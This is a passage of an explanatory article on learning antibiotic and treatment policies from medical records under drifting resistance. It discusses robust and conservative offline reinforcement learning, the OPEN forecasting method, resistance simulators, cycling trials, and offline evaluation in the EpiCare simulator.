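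In simulations with 19,500 records and a radius of 0.1, their policies had a worst-case score of 0.168, compared with 0.062 for an adapted version of the older approach. In another test, which measured the worst average reward under shifted conditions, the scores were much closer, at 0.217 and 0.202, so the advantage depends heavily on how it is measured. This version still suits resistance best because it deals with concept drift. But it uses one radius for all treatments, so it would also rank A above B.

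*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that the mix of patients may change but the effect of treatment on each kind of patient does not. When few patients are close to the point where two treatments do equally well, the error can shrink almost in proportion to 1/*n*, so doubling the records can nearly halve it. The error shrinks faster than with the other methods, but this method can't represent a drug that has stopped working.

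### The price of caution in a cancer simulation

Prostate cancer also becomes resistant to drugs, and Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to measure the downside of caution in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*. In their simulator, cells that respond to the drug abiraterone compete with resistant cells. Pausing treatment keeps some responsive cells alive, and these hold back the resistant ones. Each month, a policy determines whether to treat. During training, in a fixed share of months, an opposing algorithm picked the most harmful of 32 preset combinations of growth and competition rates.

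When the simulated disease behaved as expected, the ordinary learned policy delayed progression for 50.4 months on average, about two months longer than the cautious policies (48.1 to 48.8 months). When the opponent controlled a quarter of the months, a cautious policy trained for that level delayed progression for 46.6 months, over seven months longer than the ordinary policy (39.1 months). Training against a stronger opponent gave the best results under large changes, and training against a weaker one under small changes.

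Much of the benefit may have come from varied training rather than from preparing for the worst. When the rates varied at random each month without an opponent, the cautious policies still led by more than seven months. The opponent could also choose only from combinations the researchers had prepared, so a hospital could not expect the same protection against a kind of resistance missing from the simulator.

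### A limit on change from one episode to the next

If conditions change only slightly between episodes, it might seem possible to calculate how far a policy's performance can move. In the paper that introduced SPIN, Chandak and colleagues prove that it changes by at most *L* from one episode to the next:

$$L=\frac{\gamma R_{\max}\,\varepsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

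- γ, from 0 to just under 1, is the weight of each decision's reward relative to the reward from the decision before it.
- *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible size of a single reward, positive or negative.
- ε<sub>P</sub> is the largest change between consecutive episodes in the probabilities of a patient's next state after a given treatment, added up over all possible next states.
- ε<sub>R</sub> is the largest change in the average reward from a given treatment in a given state.

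Over *m* episodes, performance can change by at most *mL*. The table shows *L* when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and both kinds of change are at most 0.01.

| γ | Approximate number of decisions that matter | Highest possible total reward | *L* | *L* as a share of the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The bound in the last row rules out nothing, because it allows a policy to go from the best possible result to the worst in a single episode. It is this loose because a small change in one step alters the states that follow, and these effects add up over a long treatment. A better proof would not tighten the bound in general, because Chandak and colleagues give an example in which performance changes by exactly *L*.

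For a single choice of antibiotic, γ is 0 and *L* equals ε<sub>R</sub>, the change in the cure rate. Suppose a microbiologist judges that neither drug's cure rate can fall by more than 8 percentage points in a year, spread evenly over the hospital's 800 patients. Then ε<sub>R</sub> is 0.08/800 = 0.0001, and the bound for the whole year is 8 points. Starting from the year-five rates, A would cure at least 69% of patients in year six and B at least 72%, so B has the better worst case. A's true rate is 70%, one point above its minimum.

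The useful number here came from the microbiologist, not the formula, which suits gradual change better than sudden change. If a new strain could cut the cure rate by 20 points from one patient to the next, ε<sub>R</sub> would be 0.2, and after five patients the bound would cover every possible cure rate. A hospital worried about such a jump would do better to assume a limit on the total fall in the cure rate over the year.

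### Rare treatments and failing treatments

Conservative offline learning differs from preparing for the worst plausible change because it guards against treatments that are rare in the records, but not against common ones that have stopped working.

One widely used form is *conservative Q-learning*, or CQL. A Q-value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the estimated long-term result of giving treatment *a* to a patient in state *s*. Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues (2022), in *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies*, add this penalty to the usual training error:

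$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

The averages are over the recorded states and treatments, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is large when any treatment has a very high estimate, so training pushes high estimates down. The subtracted average pushes the estimates for commonly recorded treatments back up.

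Suppose the invented hospital had also given 1% of its patients a third drug, C, with an estimated cure rate of 95%, and had divided the other patients equally between A and B. The penalty would lower the estimate for C and raise the estimates for A and B, whether resistance to A was rising or falling.

In Kaushik and colleagues' work on sepsis, CQL brought the policy closer to physicians' decisions, especially for the sickest patients, who often received high doses of drugs to raise their blood pressure. This similarity is reassuring if the physicians' practice still works. The researchers compared treatment patterns and left a formal off-policy evaluation for later.

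Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, point out that CQL restricts treatments but not the states that patients reach. A series of familiar treatments can still lead to a condition that the records hardly cover. Their method, OGSRL, trains a classifier to recognize combinations of state and treatment that the records cover well, and limits how often a policy may leave them. It also sets safety limits based on medical knowledge. On sepsis records, they estimated that mortality would be 78% lower under OGSRL than under the clinicians' decisions.

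That estimate depends on stationarity, and the classifier would accept A because A has plenty of records. The medical limits are more promising, because a hospital could use them to exclude any drug whose current resistance rate is too high. But that rule would need recent laboratory results, and those results, not the offline learning, would provide the protection.

### Checking treatments at the time of use

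A hospital can add a filter that checks each recommendation before the patient receives it, instead of making the policy itself robust. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a filter, called a *shield*, on simulated patients with diabetes. They trained policies with eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, using one patient for each combination of diabetes type and age group. They then tested the policies on patients whose bodies responded differently to insulin and food.

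With seven of the eight algorithms, the share of time that glucose stayed in the healthy range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points on the new patients. The eighth did badly even on the patients it was trained on. The policies had learned safety limits that suited their training patients but not the new ones.

The shield forecasts the patient's glucose after each of the policy's preferred treatments and discourages those likely to make it too low or too high. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, it raised time in the healthy range by about 14 percentage points for two of the better algorithms, to 93% and 95%. But among type 2 patients without pumps, gains ranged from less than 1 point to about 12, and three algorithms produced more variable glucose levels. The shield also did little for the algorithm that had failed in training, since it can only adjust the choices a policy offers.

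The shield needs an accurate forecast for the individual patient, which it builds from recent glucose readings, insulin doses and meals. It also needs an estimate of how wrong the forecast may be. Glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre is dangerous, so the shield uses a threshold of 80 to leave room for error. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the forecast is at most 10 too high with a probability of, say, 95%, any treatment that passes this check keeps glucose above 70 with at least that probability.

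The equivalent for an antibiotic would be a forecast of whether this patient's bacteria will resist it. Glucose readings arrive throughout the day, but empirical treatment starts before a culture result is available. A shield could still block a drug that failed against the patient's last infection, or use a rapid test where one exists. If the shield relied on the same old records as the policy, it would allow A just as readily.

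### Who should set the limit?

Past changes are one guide to the limit. Blanchet and colleagues suggest measuring how much earlier environments differed, as they did with voting records from different cities in Michigan. A hospital could compare years this way, but the result depends on which baseline it subtracts the change from. A's largest recorded fall from one year to the next was 6 points. Subtracting that from its five-year average gives 81%, which is still better than B. At the invented hospital, the allowance for sampling error would narrowly block A, but with a hundred times as many patients, A would pass. Subtracting the same 6 points from year five's 77% gives 71%, very close to what happened. A hospital should therefore apply the limit to its latest results, even though they are less precise. With only four year-to-year changes on record, it still can't learn much about rare,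 larger ones.

Blanchet and colleagues also suggest treating caution as insurance. The hospital decides how many cures it would give up if nothing changed, then prepares for the largest set of possible futures that keeps the loss within that limit. This bases the amount of protection on the loss the hospital will accept, without measuring how much protection it needs.

The people who set the limit may have a stake in how wide it is. A company selling a recommender has reason to prefer a narrow limit, because a wide one would block many of its recommendations. A hospital committee has reason to prefer a wide limit if it expects to be blamed when a new policy fails but not when existing practice does. It would be safer for a microbiologist to set a limit for each drug before anyone calculates which policy it favours.

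Caution can do as much harm as overconfidence when the default drug is losing its effect. Suppose the hospital already gives everyone A and is considering B. It assumes A will keep its latest cure rate of 77%, but allows for B's rate to fall 5 points, from 80% to 75%. It therefore keeps A, which cures 70% of patients the next year, while B would have cured 80%. That causes as many extra failures as wrongly switching to A did in the original example. If the hospital had allowed for the same 5-point fall in A's rate, to 72%, it would have switched to B.

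Even when the limits are fair to both drugs, the method considers the same set of futures whichever policy the hospital chooses. Resistance to a broad-spectrum drug held in reserve may be low and steady, which would give the drug a narrow limit and an excellent worst case. The max-min rule could then recommend it for everyone, even though resistance may have stayed low only because doctors seldom used it.

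## The case for treating prescribing as a cause of resistance

Supporters of modelling the effect of prescribing on resistance argue that retraining, forecasting and worst-case limits all leave out the policy itself as a cause of drift. Giving everyone a reserve drug would favour the strains that resist it and end the light use that may have kept it effective. One doctor's prescribing has little effect on resistance, but a recommender that advises every doctor in a region can move thousands of prescriptions to a single drug. A hospital that tracks falling cure rates but not their cause can keep choosing the drug whose use is lowering them.

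### A drug that wins every year and loses over ten

Suppose a hospital treats 800 patients a year with one of two drugs, X and Y. At the start, X cures 90% and Y cures 85%. Each year in which everyone gets X lowers both cure rates by 3 percentage points, because the bacteria that survive X also tend to resist Y, which is called *cross-resistance*. Using Y doesn't lower either cure rate.

| Year | X's cure rate if everyone gets X | Y's cure rate if everyone gets X | Y's cure rate if everyone gets Y |
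|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 87% | 82% | 85% |
| 3 | 84% | 79% | 85% |
| 5 | 78% | 73% | 85% |
| 10 | 63% | 58% | 85% |
| Ten-year average | 76.5% | 71.5% | 85% |

A doctor who compares the two drugs in any given year will find that X cures 5 percentage points more patients. Yet over ten years, always using X cures 76.5% of patients and always using Y cures 85%, a difference of 680 patients. After four years, a hospital that always uses X has still cured slightly more patients in total than it would have with Y (85.5% against 85%).

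Retraining doesn't help here. At every update, X is ahead by 5 points in the recent records, so the new policy is the same as the old one. An alarm would go off as X's cure rate fell, but returning to the old drug, Y, no longer undoes the harm, because Y cures only 70% after five years of X.

Forecasting fails too, and how it fails depends on which drug the recorded patients received. Suppose 98% of patients received Y and 2% received X over five years. If the harm is proportional to the use of X, both cure rates fell by 0.06 points a year, which is too small a change to detect with 16 patients a year on X. The trend lines are flat, and the forecast for X stays at 90%. If the records instead come from years of heavy X use, both cure rates fall by 3 points a year. The forecast for Y then keeps falling, although Y's decline would stop if the hospital switched to Y. X stays 5 points ahead in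 the forecast, so the hospital keeps using it.

A planner who knew the effect of X could do slightly better than always using Y. Using X for a year adds 5 points that year and subtracts 3 points from every later year, so in a ten-year plan X is worth using only in the last two years. Eight years of Y followed by two of X give an average of 85.7%. This gain exists only because the average excludes the years after the tenth, when both drugs would each be 6 points weaker.

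### OPEN: forecasting change that a policy causes

Chandak and colleagues use a similar example to introduce OPEN, their method for evaluating a policy from old records when past actions affect future conditions. A robot can do its daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers later rewards for both walking and running. A method that models the wear as independent of the robot's choices will select running every day, because running always earns more on the day itself.

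Like the forecasting methods, OPEN tracks only a policy's performance. Its main assumption is *higher-order stationarity*, which means that conditions may change, but the way they change stays the same. In the example of X and Y, cure rates fall from year to year, but a year of X causes a 3-point drop in year nine, just as it did in year one. OPEN also assumes that the policy's recent performance and the treatments given in the meantime are enough to predict its next performance.

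The procedure has five steps:

1. Use importance sampling to estimate how the new policy would have performed in each past episode.
2. Remove some of the noise by predicting each episode's performance from earlier estimates.
3. Fit a rule that predicts performance in the next episode from these cleaned-up values.
4. In fitting the rule, weight each pair of consecutive episodes by how much more or less likely the new policy was to take the actions recorded in both.
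5. Apply the rule repeatedly, feeding each prediction back in, to forecast as many future episodes as needed.

Ordinary importance sampling would need only the weight for the second episode in each pair, where it corrects for what the doctors prescribed when the outcome occurred. OPEN also weights the first episode, because what doctors prescribed then affected the conditions that followed. In symbols:

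$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V_{i+1}(\pi)\mid V_i(\pi)=v\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[\rho_i\,\hat V_{i+1}(\pi)\mid V_i(\pi)=v\big]$$

The left side is how well the new policy π would perform in the next episode if the hospital used π now. On the right, ρ<sub>i</sub> is the importance weight for the current episode, and *V̂*<sub>i+1</sub>(π) is the usual importance-sampling estimate for the next episode.

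Suppose each episode is a whole year in which everyone gets the same drug, and the hospital chose X in a quarter of years and Y in the rest. X now cures 90% of patients. After a year of X it would cure 87%, and after a year of Y still 90%. The plain average of these outcomes is 0.25 × 87 + 0.75 × 90 = 89.25%, so X loses 0.75 points a year when the hospital mostly uses Y. To estimate the decline under a policy that always gives X, we give years of X a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and years of Y a weight of 0. The weighted average is 0.25 × 4 × 87 = 87%, which is the correct decline of 3 points.

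### Why noisy estimates bias the forecast

Fitting the rule in step 3 is harder than an ordinary regression. Random errors in the outcome that a regression predicts tend to cancel out as records accumulate. Errors in the input do not, and here the input is itself an estimate from importance sampling. For a simple rule in which next performance equals θ times current performance, Chandak and colleagues show that the naive estimate approaches:

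$$\theta\;\frac{\sum_i V_i^2}{\sum_i V_i^2+\sum_i \eta_i^2}$$

The *V<sub>i</sub>* are the true performances and the η<sub>i</sub> are the errors in estimating them. The larger the errors, the closer the result is to zero.

In the earlier example of drugs A and B, doctors gave A to half the patients, so under a policy of always giving A, each patient's weighted outcome is either 0 or 2. With a cure rate of 87%, errors of that size shrink the fitted θ to about 0.43 times its true value. Even if A's cure rate never changed, the fitted rule would predict that the rate falls by more than half from one patient to the next. More records would not help, because each new record has its own error.

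The fix, borrowed from economics and statistics, is to use an *instrumental variable*, a second quantity that is correlated with the true input but not with its errors. OPEN uses estimates from earlier episodes as this variable. If performance changes gradually, the estimate for one episode helps predict the true performance in the next, but not the random error in measuring it. Predicting each value from earlier ones therefore keeps the signal and averages out much of the noise. Chandak and colleagues prove that, with linear rules, the resulting estimate of θ approaches the true value as records accumulate.

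This requires consecutive episodes to be correlated, and the estimates become very unstable when that correlation is weak. OPEN limits another source of instability by applying the importance weights to the regression's squared errors instead of to the outcomes, so a single extreme weight can't produce an extreme outcome.

### How OPEN performed

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulations, each with 2,000 recorded episodes and 200 future ones to predict:

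- **The walking and running robot.** All change comes from the robot's own actions.
- **Mountain Car.** The car loses acceleration in proportion to how fast it has been driving, so the change is again active.
- **Insulin dosing.** As in the tests of SPIN, the change is passive.
- **Air ambulances.** Four aircraft serve 34 zones in a region of conflict. The rate of urgent calls rises and falls for outside reasons, and each aircraft gets slower the more it flies, so the change is mixed.

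Chandak and colleagues compared OPEN with a version of importance sampling that ignores change, the same method restricted to the latest 400 episodes, and Prognosticator, which assumes passive change. The method that ignores change worked well when nothing changed, but its bias grew as change sped up. Prognosticator followed the changes better, and OPEN better still, even for insulin dosing, where the change was passive. They attribute that result to the waves Prognosticator fits to past performance, which miss the trend if there are too few and extrapolate badly if there are too many.

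In one run with the robot, the records came from a policy that mostly walked, and the policy being evaluated ran more often. The second policy's performance had declined slowly in the past and would decline much faster once it controlled the robot. OPEN predicted the faster decline, which extrapolating the past trend could not have done.

When change was fast, OPEN's predictions sometimes varied so much that the overall error was large despite the low bias. OPEN also gives a single forecast with no bounds, and Chandak and colleagues write that using it as it stands where safety is critical "would be irresponsible". A hospital would have to choose between a guarantee that assumes stationarity and a forecast that allows for active change but has no guarantee.

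With antibiotics, it is also hard to choose what to count as an episode. If each patient is an episode, one prescription of X lowers later cure rates by 3/800 of a point, far too little to detect from one patient to the next. If each year is an episode, its weight is the product of 800 ratios, one per patient, which has 241 digits when every ratio is 2. Like any method based on importance sampling, OPEN also can't evaluate X if everyone in the records took Y. Records from many hospitals with different prescribing habits might make it possible to compare X and Y, as long as the hospitals were otherwise similar.

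### Simulating prescribing and resistance together

If researchers can't estimate the effect of prescribing from records, they can build an assumed effect into a simulator and look for policies that do well there. Lee and Blumberg released software for this, *abx_amr_simulator*, in March 2026. It represents resistance to each drug as a leaky balloon. Every prescription pumps in air, and the balloon slowly deflates when doctors use the drug less. An S-shaped curve converts the pressure into the chance that a new infection resists the drug. The user sets how steeply resistance rises, how fast it decays and how much one drug's use raises resistance to another.

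At each step, the simulator generates patients and a policy chooses a drug for each or withholds treatment. The policy then receives a score:

$$R=(1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{individual}}+\lambda\,R_{\text{community}}$$

The individual part counts the benefits and harms to the patients treated at that step, and the community part penalizes resistance. The user sets the relative weight of the two parts by choosing λ, between 0 and 1.

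In the March version of the simulator, resistance levels change during a run, but the rules that govern them do not. Lee and Blumberg plan to add changing rules, including permanent effects of prolonged use. Until then, the simulator assumes fixed rules, much as OPEN does. A new strain that becomes resistant to the drug after far fewer prescriptions would violate that assumption.

*Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship* (May 2026) used this software to train two main kinds of agent. A *flat* agent chooses a treatment directly. A *hierarchical* agent chooses among 9 or 15 ready-made prescribing rules, such as treating only patients above a certain risk, and can change rules at any step. Some agents of each kind also had a memory of recent steps.

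The study compared the agents with a fixed rule meant to imitate current practice. The rule gives each patient the drug with the highest expected benefit to that patient, or no drug if none has a positive expected benefit. All agents trained with λ set to 0, so they received no direct penalty for resistance. Any restraint they learned came from the treatment failures that resistance caused later in the run.

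### Results with late and noisy surveillance

With accurate and current information, the fixed rule did fairly well. Resistance to each drug settled at about 33% under that rule, and the hierarchical agents kept it lower. The flat agents did poorly whenever there were two drugs, even with perfect information, because they didn't link current prescriptions to failures much later.

The study then updated the resistance figures only once every 90 steps, with random noise and a downward bias of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows median scores over 60 runs (higher is better).

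| Policy and information | One drug | Two drugs | Two drugs with cross-resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, perfect information | −218.5 | −123.8 | −154.4 |
| Hierarchical agent, perfect information | −209.4 | −95.5 | −126.4 |
| Hierarchical agent, late and noisy information | −215.2 | −102.7 | −138.9 |
| Hierarchical agent with memory, late and noisy information | −206.2 | −100.4 | −126.8 |

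Poor surveillance lowered the hierarchical agents' scores by at most a tenth, and by at most a twentieth for those with memory. Both still did better than the fixed rule had done with perfect information. The flat agents learned to prescribe heavily just after each update and to cut back as the data got older.

In the hardest tests, information about patients was also noisy, and each step brought ten patients instead of one. The fixed rule drove resistance towards 100%. The hierarchical agents kept resistance low, with more successful treatments and fewer failures, but memory no longer helped.

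*Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship* identifies the larger number of patients as the likely cause of the fixed rule's collapse, because with one patient per step the rule could do only limited damage before the results showed. Poor surveillance alone does not explain the collapse. Boston's doctors also hold broad-spectrum drugs in reserve, and the rule has no equivalent safeguard.

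The more basic limit is that the agents learned by trial and error inside the simulator, not from patient records. They could make a drug ineffective thousands of times while learning to avoid doing so. What they learned is only as good as the simulator's balloon model of resistance, and the study acknowledges that nobody knows the true shape of the resistance curve in a community. A hospital would first have to estimate how quickly its own resistance rises when a drug is used and falls when it isn't, and OPEN struggles to extract this same information from records.

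### Steering the evolution of a single population

Researchers know more about how bacteria respond to drugs in the laboratory. In *Reinforcement Learning informs optimal treatment strategies to limit antibiotic resistance* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Weaver, Maltas and Scott simulated *E. coli* with four possible mutations in one resistance gene. They used laboratory measurements of how each of the 16 combinations of mutations grows under 15 related antibiotics. Each day for 20 days, a reinforcement learning agent chose a drug to keep growth as low as possible.

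Agents given only the population's growth did better than random choice in 98 of 100 training runs, and on average they beat every alternation between two drugs. Agents given the mutations came close to the best possible policy. With heavy noise in the measurements, average growth was 1.41, compared with 1.88 under random choice. The best policy used cefotaxime more than half the time. Bacteria with many of the possible combinations of mutations grow poorly under that drug, and a well-chosen sequence of drugs can trap them at one of those combinations.

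*Pervasive and diverse collateral sensitivity profiles inform optimal strategies* used measurements for six drugs and also found a benefit from planning far ahead. Resistance to one drug sometimes made bacteria more susceptible to another, and drug sequences chosen for their long-term effects limited resistance better than simple cycles that exploit this effect. In *Reinforcement learning for adaptive control of phenotypically heterogeneous bacterial populations*, the agents learned to pause treatment and let the bacteria grow, which restored their susceptibility.

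These results show that a policy can steer evolution when it is applied repeatedly to the same bacterial population. A doctor choosing an empirical treatment sees a different patient each time, usually without knowing the species of bacteria, and could not justify deliberately letting an infection grow in someone with sepsis. Weaver and colleagues also gave each agent 10,000 daily observations to learn from.

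### Hospital trials of cycling and mixing

Intensive care units have tried to control resistance by changing the order in which they use antibiotics. In *cycling*, one drug is the first choice for everyone for some weeks, then another replaces it. In *mixing*, the first choice changes with each new patient. Some mathematical models predict that using a single drug for long periods favours resistance more than varying the drugs does. *Implications of stress-induced genetic variation for minimizing multidrug resistance in bacteria* (Obolski and Hadany, 2012) reports that the better strategy depends on how the bacteria acquire resistance.

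The largest trial, reported by van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2018) in *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance*, found no significant difference in resistance between cycling and mixing. Eight units in five European countries used each strategy for nine months, in random order, with three classes of drug. Cycling periods lasted six weeks. Monthly swabs detected resistant bacteria in 23% of patients during cycling and 22% during mixing. After adjustment, the rate under mixing was 1.04 times the rate under cycling (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.29).

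In *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing*, Van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2022) later followed individual patients in seven of the units. They found that 7.3% acquired resistant bacteria during cycling and 5.1% during mixing. The adjusted odds were 38% lower with mixing, but the confidence interval ran from 62% lower to no difference. Doctors also took fewer cultures during mixing, which may have hidden some cases. After excluding an outbreak, a smaller study in one unit, *Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use*, found that more patients acquired resistant bacteria during mixing (19.3%) than during cycling (15.4%), but that difference was not significant either.

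These trials tested the timing of drug use, not the amount, because both strategies used roughly the same amount of each drug. They therefore don't show that prescribing matters little. In the example of X and Y, switching drugs every year and switching with every patient would both halve the use of X, and both would lower cure rates by an average of 1.5 points a year. A trial that compared them would find no difference, even though X causes all of the decline. The trials are evidence against the idea that a recommender could slow resistance just by reordering the same prescriptions on a fixed schedule.

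### What one course of treatment does to one patient

The effect of prescribing is much easier to see within a single patient. Stracy, Snitser and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing treatment-induced emergence of antibiotic resistance in bacterial infections*, analysed 140,349 treated urinary infections from an Israeli health service. Even when the drug suited the infection, 9.2% of patients had another infection within four weeks. More than 30% of the recurrent infections had gained resistance to the drug the patient had just taken, and after ciprofloxacin 59% had. Patients who received a suitable drug had fewer recurrences overall than untreated patients, but a greater number of resistant recurrences.

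To find out where the resistance came from, the researchers sequenced *E. coli* from 510 patients before and after treatment. In 93% of the cases that gained resistance, the second infection came from a different strain. They found no case in which the original strain had become resistant through a mutation in the drug's target. Treatment had apparently cleared the original strain and allowed a resistant one, which the patient probably already carried, to replace it.

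The patient's history often shows signs of such a strain. Resistance in an infection up to four years earlier still predicted a resistant recurrence. When Stracy and colleagues chose the suitable drug with the lowest predicted risk for each patient, the overall predicted risk fell by 70%, and by 48% when they kept the total use of each drug the same and changed only who received it. These figures are predictions from records, not trial results, but they suggest that matching drugs to patients can achieve what fixed rotation did not.

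Offline learning can also address this part of the problem. A hospital can count a resistant infection in the following month as part of the episode's outcome, and the records show how often this happens after each drug. The effects on other patients don't appear in any one episode.

### Hospitals that share their bacteria

*Bacteremia in Patients with Solid Organ Cancer* shows why it is hard to tell how much a hospital's prescribing raises its own resistance rate. On one cancer ward, the share of resistant infections fell although antibiotic use was high. One type of resistant *E. coli* kept increasing there, as it did in the surrounding community, so its causes may lie outside the hospital. Resistant *Klebsiella* became less common as doctors prescribed less of two drugs, but the study was not designed to establish cause. The evidence for a link looks stronger at the national level. Chen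 and Fu (2018), in *Social learning of prescribing behavior can promote population optimum of antibiotic use*, cite studies in which national guidelines reduced antibiotic use and resistance fell significantly.

If bacteria move freely between hospitals, each hospital bears only part of the harm it causes. Suppose five hospitals of equal size share their bacteria, so that each one's use of X lowers cure rates at all five by 0.6 points a year. The table shows one hospital's average cure rate over ten years.

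| | The other four use Y | The other four use X |
|---|---|---|
| This hospital uses Y | 85% | 74.2% |
| This hospital uses X | 87.3% | 76.5% |

X is better for this hospital whatever the others do, so a recommender that correctly models the effect of prescribing, but only within one hospital, would still choose X. If all five hospitals choose X, each cures 76.5% of its patients instead of 85%. If all five use the same recommender, its developer could plan for them together and choose Y, but the shared software could also move all five to X at once.

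Chen and Fu describe such overuse as a *tragedy of the commons*, in which people acting in their own interest exhaust something they share. In their model, susceptible bacteria dominate when prescribing is below a threshold, and resistant ones take over above it. A threshold like this would be difficult for OPEN to handle, because records from below it contain little evidence of what happens above it. Chandak and colleagues give a similar example of their assumption failing, in which a motor wears out with no loss of performance until it breaks.

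### Present patients and later ones

Once a model includes the harm that prescribing does to future patients, someone has to decide how much that harm should count against the benefit to current patients. In the first year of the X and Y example, choosing Y means 40 more treatment failures among the hospital's 800 current patients. Choosing X that year means 24 more failures in each of the remaining nine years, or 216 in total, among patients who can't yet be identified.

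The two groups overlap more than this suggests. In Stracy and colleagues' data, many of the people harmed by resistance that treatment had selected for were the treated patients themselves, a few weeks later. In these cases, the drug that is better in the long run is also better for the person taking it. The conflict remains when the resistant strain spreads to someone else.

The factor γ, a technical setting that gives later rewards less weight, can also hide the harm to later patients. Developers often set γ to 0.99. If each step is one patient, all later patients together then count as much as 99 patients. One prescription of X lowers the cure rate for each later patient by 3/800 of a point, a weighted total of about 0.4 points, while the present patient gains 5. The system will therefore keep choosing X. It would favour Y only if γ exceeded about 0.9992. A developer who keeps the usual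 value puts the present patient's gain ahead of the harm to later patients, perhaps without noticing.

By contrast, the agents in the May 2026 study learned to withhold antibiotics from almost all low-risk patients when they could tell patients apart by risk. On average, 56% of those low-risk patients had a bacterial infection. The simulation allowed some of them to recover untreated, and the policy produced better overall results, but few doctors would tell a patient with a probable infection to go without treatment to improve results overall.

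One position leaves the choice to the treating doctor, whose first duty is to the current patient. The fixed rule in the study works this way, and so does each hospital that prefers X in the table above. Chen and Fu would leave the decision with prescribers but promptly show them the collective harm from resistance. In their model, a quick response leads to the best level of prescribing for the population without a central authority, while a slow one leads to repeated swings between overprescribing and underprescribing. Late surveillance data would therefore weaken this approach. They leave open who should get treatment.

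Public bodies already help set the balance. McMaster University's *McMaster researchers begin rolling out national recommendations for the prescription of antibiotics* describes new Canadian guidance that the country's public health agency commissioned in 2024 to encourage more prudent use. A national body can take account of harm that spreads beyond one hospital, and it can publish its reasons, whereas a value of γ in a company's code comes with no explanation.

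The cycling trial offers a precedent for combining a common rule with a doctor's judgement. The protocol set the first-choice drug, and doctors could depart from it only for the patient's safety, for example because of an allergy or known resistant bacteria. Ethics boards at every site waived individual consent. That may be acceptable when, as in the trial, nobody expects one strategy to be worse for the patient. Waiving consent is harder to justify when a recommender chooses a drug known to cure 85% of patients over one known to cure 90%. Many patients with a bladder infection might agree to this, since they can usually try a second drug. In sepsis, the present patient's claim to the more effective drug is much stronger than that of future patients.

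## The case for testing on new patients before use

Sceptics argue that estimates from old medical records are too unreliable to justify a new treatment policy, even when the bacteria don't change. They think a hospital should test a policy on current patients before relying on it, even with better forecasts or wider safety margins.

Researchers can't tell from real records how unreliable the estimates are, because nobody knows how well an untried policy would have done. Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024), in *EpiCare*, describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because a policy can't be used until someone has evaluated its safety, but only using it would test it directly. They built a simulator in which they could compare the estimates with how well the policies actually performed.

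### Estimates compared with true performance

EpiCare simulates care over several visits. Each patient has a hidden disease state, and the policy's only information is the patient's symptoms, which overlap between states. At each visit the policy chooses one of 16 treatments, until the patient goes into remission or the episode reaches its time limit. Hargrave and colleagues generated eight simulated diseases and, for each, a randomised trial of 131,072 patients. They trained policies on the trial data with five recent offline learning methods and two simpler ones, then measured each policy's true performance on 1,000 new patients. They also estimated each policy's performance with five off-policy evaluation methods, using records from another 131,072 patients.

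The test conditions favoured the estimates. Treatment was partly random and did not depend on the hidden state, the diseases never changed, and the test records covered about 45 times as many patients as the largest real trial of this kind.

Three of the five recent methods produced policies that beat the simulated doctors. The best was CQL, the conservative method that lowers its value estimates for rare treatments. The table shows true scores on one disease and the typical error of three evaluation methods across all eight diseases. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes extreme estimates less likely.

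| Learning method | True score | Error of importance sampling | Error of weighted importance sampling | Error of a model of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 79.4 | 37.7 | 10.7 | 106.4 |
| IQL | 76.5 | 37.1 | 35.0 | 46.9 |
| TD3+BC | 71.3 | 81.0 | 36.2 | 50.6 |
| AWAC | 30.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 11.8 |
| EDAC | 7.2 | 32.7 | 61.4 | 23.0 |
| Copying the recorded choices | 24.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 12.3 |

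On that disease the simulated doctors scored somewhere between 42 and 50, so CQL's true lead over them was 30 to 37 points. Ordinary importance sampling had an error at least as large as that lead. Weighted importance sampling was accurate enough for CQL but not for IQL, whose true score was almost as high, and a hospital with only its records couldn't tell whether its own estimate was accurate enough. The estimates were reliable only for AWAC and simple copying, the two policies closest to the recorded choices, and both did worse than the doctors.

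Learning also needed a lot of data. The first method to beat the doctors, a simple one called DQN, needed 2,048 patients to do so, and with fewer than 256 it did worse than choosing at random. The largest real trial of this kind had 2,876 patients, and clinical trials more typically have hundreds.

Most hospital records come from ordinary practice. In the simulation, such records were less useful than trial data because the simulated doctors tried a narrower range of treatments. When Hargrave and colleagues trained on the doctors' records instead of trial data, CQL's score fell from 79.4 to 54.3 and DQN's from 77.0 to −59.6.

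The diseases in EpiCare are invented, but Hargrave and colleagues expect real care to be harder. Empirical treatment is easier to evaluate because it often involves only one decision, and susceptibility results like Boston's need no weighting. The sceptics' objection therefore applies more strongly to recovery and side effects than to whether the bacteria are susceptible to a drug.

### Random doses that outscored doctors

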